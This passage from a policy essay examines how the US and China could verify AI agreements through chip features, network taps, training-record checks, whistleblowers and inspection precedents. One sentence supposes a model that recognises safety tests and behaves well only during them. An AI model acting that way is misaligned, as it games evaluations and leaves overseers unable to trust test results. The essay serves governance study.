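Leading AI chips already contain some of the technology, including a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read in full. Britain's AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test an AI system confidentially. In principle, a chip could also sign a record of every job it ran, which would give inspectors more precise evidence than any other method. But the Chinese government would have to trust chips designed in California, and the American government would have to trust Huawei's. The technology's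 security is also poor. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. Power meters could show whether the chips were working harder than the declared jobs required. Taps on the network cables could record what the computers sent to one another. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how such taps could protect secrets:

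1. The taps turn the data on the cables into hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the codes.
2. The owner of the data centre keeps the full records.
3. Inspectors choose a few codes at random and ask for the matching records.
4. The owner puts those records into a sealed group of computers, which repeats the work and checks that it matches. The only thing that comes out is an agreed answer, such as whether the job was allowed.

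Cankaya argues that random checks work because a secret project has to stay hidden every time. If the checks had a 3 percent chance of finding a secret training run on any given day, they would have about a 94 percent chance of finding it within 90 days. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others, but a way of hiding the run that worked on the first day might work on every other day too.

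False alarms are another problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily. Washington and Beijing would need to agree in advance on a procedure for telling a faulty sensor from a violation of the agreement.

Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might develop and install devices beside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and a precise system might need millions of devices. Cankaya reports in *All hands on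 deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that specialists at a 2026 workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic version that would work with existing data centres, but had not yet published the design. These estimates come largely from people who want the technology to succeed, and nobody has tested it on a government determined to cheat.

### Training records

Inspectors could also check the records of a finished training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so inspectors could use trusted computers to repeat the training from a randomly chosen copy and check whether the result roughly matches the next one. A match would be good evidence that the declared run took place, but it wouldn't rule out a second run elsewhere, and a developer might be able to forge records that pass simple versions of the test.

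This check involves a company's most valuable secrets, including its model weights, training data and code. Harack and colleagues would therefore run it in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. Building one that resists the world's best hackers is an open research problem.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are the checks that governments could set up fastest. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and keeping that many people quiet about a banned project would be hard. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their answers. A formal whistleblower programme could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, and perhaps rewards. To protect other secrets, the two sides could agree on a short list of permitted questions.

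Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work against a small, loyal team. It would probably work worst in China, where the state already restricts some AI researchers' travel. American staff face pressure too, and Baker and colleagues mention reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, conclude that no single method is foolproof and that governments should combine several. Three independent methods that each caught half of all cheating would together catch about 88 percent, above the 73 percent that Beijing needed in the earlier example. In practice, the combined figure would be lower because the methods would often miss the same cheating. A government that hid a data centre well enough to fool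 satellites would probably also choose staff who were unlikely to report it.

### Computing power is easier to check than safety

A cap on computing power limits a quantity, which can be measured with meters and records. Cutting corners is mostly about the quality of work. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint means taking full care with a system that the state may still build, so each side would need to see how much care the other was taking, and counting chips would reveal little about that.

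Some parts of safety work do leave evidence that inspectors could check. A sealed computer could run an agreed test on the actual model and report the score. Records from the network taps could show when a developer first used a model on a large scale. One sample rule Cankaya lists would require developers to get a model approved before using it, even inside their own company. This would cover the internal systems that China's current filing process misses.

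Checking that a safety test took place is feasible, but checking that it was done properly would be very hard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's definition of AI verification includes whether developers have properly conducted safety testing, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Baker and colleagues say that working out which technical rules would achieve a policy's purpose is still an unsolved problem. A developer could pass every required test with a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. It could also assign two junior employees to a review that needed 20 experts.

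Negotiators could partly get around this with a compulsory waiting period that barred both countries from using a new model on a large scale until, say, three months after its training ended. Inspectors could check the dates without judging the quality of anyone's work, and a developer would gain no time by skipping its tests. It might still do the tests badly, but it would have less reason to. The rule would need a clear definition of when training ends, because developers update their models constantly. It would also miss small-scale use, such as a few hundred chips secretly running an AI researcher.

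### Missiles, uranium and chemical plants

The most intrusive superpower inspections came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Americans could X-ray containers as they left the factory, because a missile the treaty allowed looked much like a banned one. Harack and colleagues say new ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty possible. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

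Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles. A trained model is much harder to track because someone can copy it onto a few drives and carry it out of the building.

IAEA inspectors have had more trouble detecting undeclared nuclear work than checking what countries declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those inspectors regularly visited. Most countries have since accepted broader inspections, but according to Baker and colleagues, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these services too, which would give the United States and China much more influence over it than smaller countries would have.

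Chemical weapons inspections are the closest precedent for checking compliance while protecting commercial secrets. Since 1997, international inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants, whose owners can cover equipment that is irrelevant to the inspection. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, but none has ever done so. The right to demand a visit may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, though governments are evidently reluctant to make the accusation that a demand implies.

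### Would either government let inspectors in?

China's leaders have been suspicious of American proposals for limits. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for restrictions as "a trap".

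China has accepted some foreign inspections, including hundreds under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has been warier about nuclear weapons. In the 1996 nuclear test ban negotiations, China pushed to make inspections of suspicious sites harder to start, and the final text requires 30 of 51 council members to approve them. A weaker military power has good reason to hide its weakness, and a country behind in AI may too.

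Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei has proposed such evaluators for American companies. This would be useful practice for international inspection, but admitting an American auditor is a much smaller step for Anthropic than admitting a Chinese one.

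The United States has also resisted inspections. In 2001 it rejected a plan to add them to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had secretly violated for years. American officials said the plan would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. American AI companies could make the same argument, and they have more to lose than their Chinese rivals because their models are better.

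In May 2026, an expert told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Washington has since opened a dialogue, but a Russian state media report on Bessent's November speech, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), doesn't mention inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

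Both governments also lack information about their own companies. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AISI has almost $90 million. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central testing body. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

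Both countries could do some of the preparation without admitting foreign inspectors. Each could require its own developers to report large training runs and serious incidents, which would give it information it could declare later. American and Chinese engineers could also work together in an ordinary laboratory, with no secret models nearby, to design a monitoring device and try to break it. Each government would then learn whether its own experts trusted the result.
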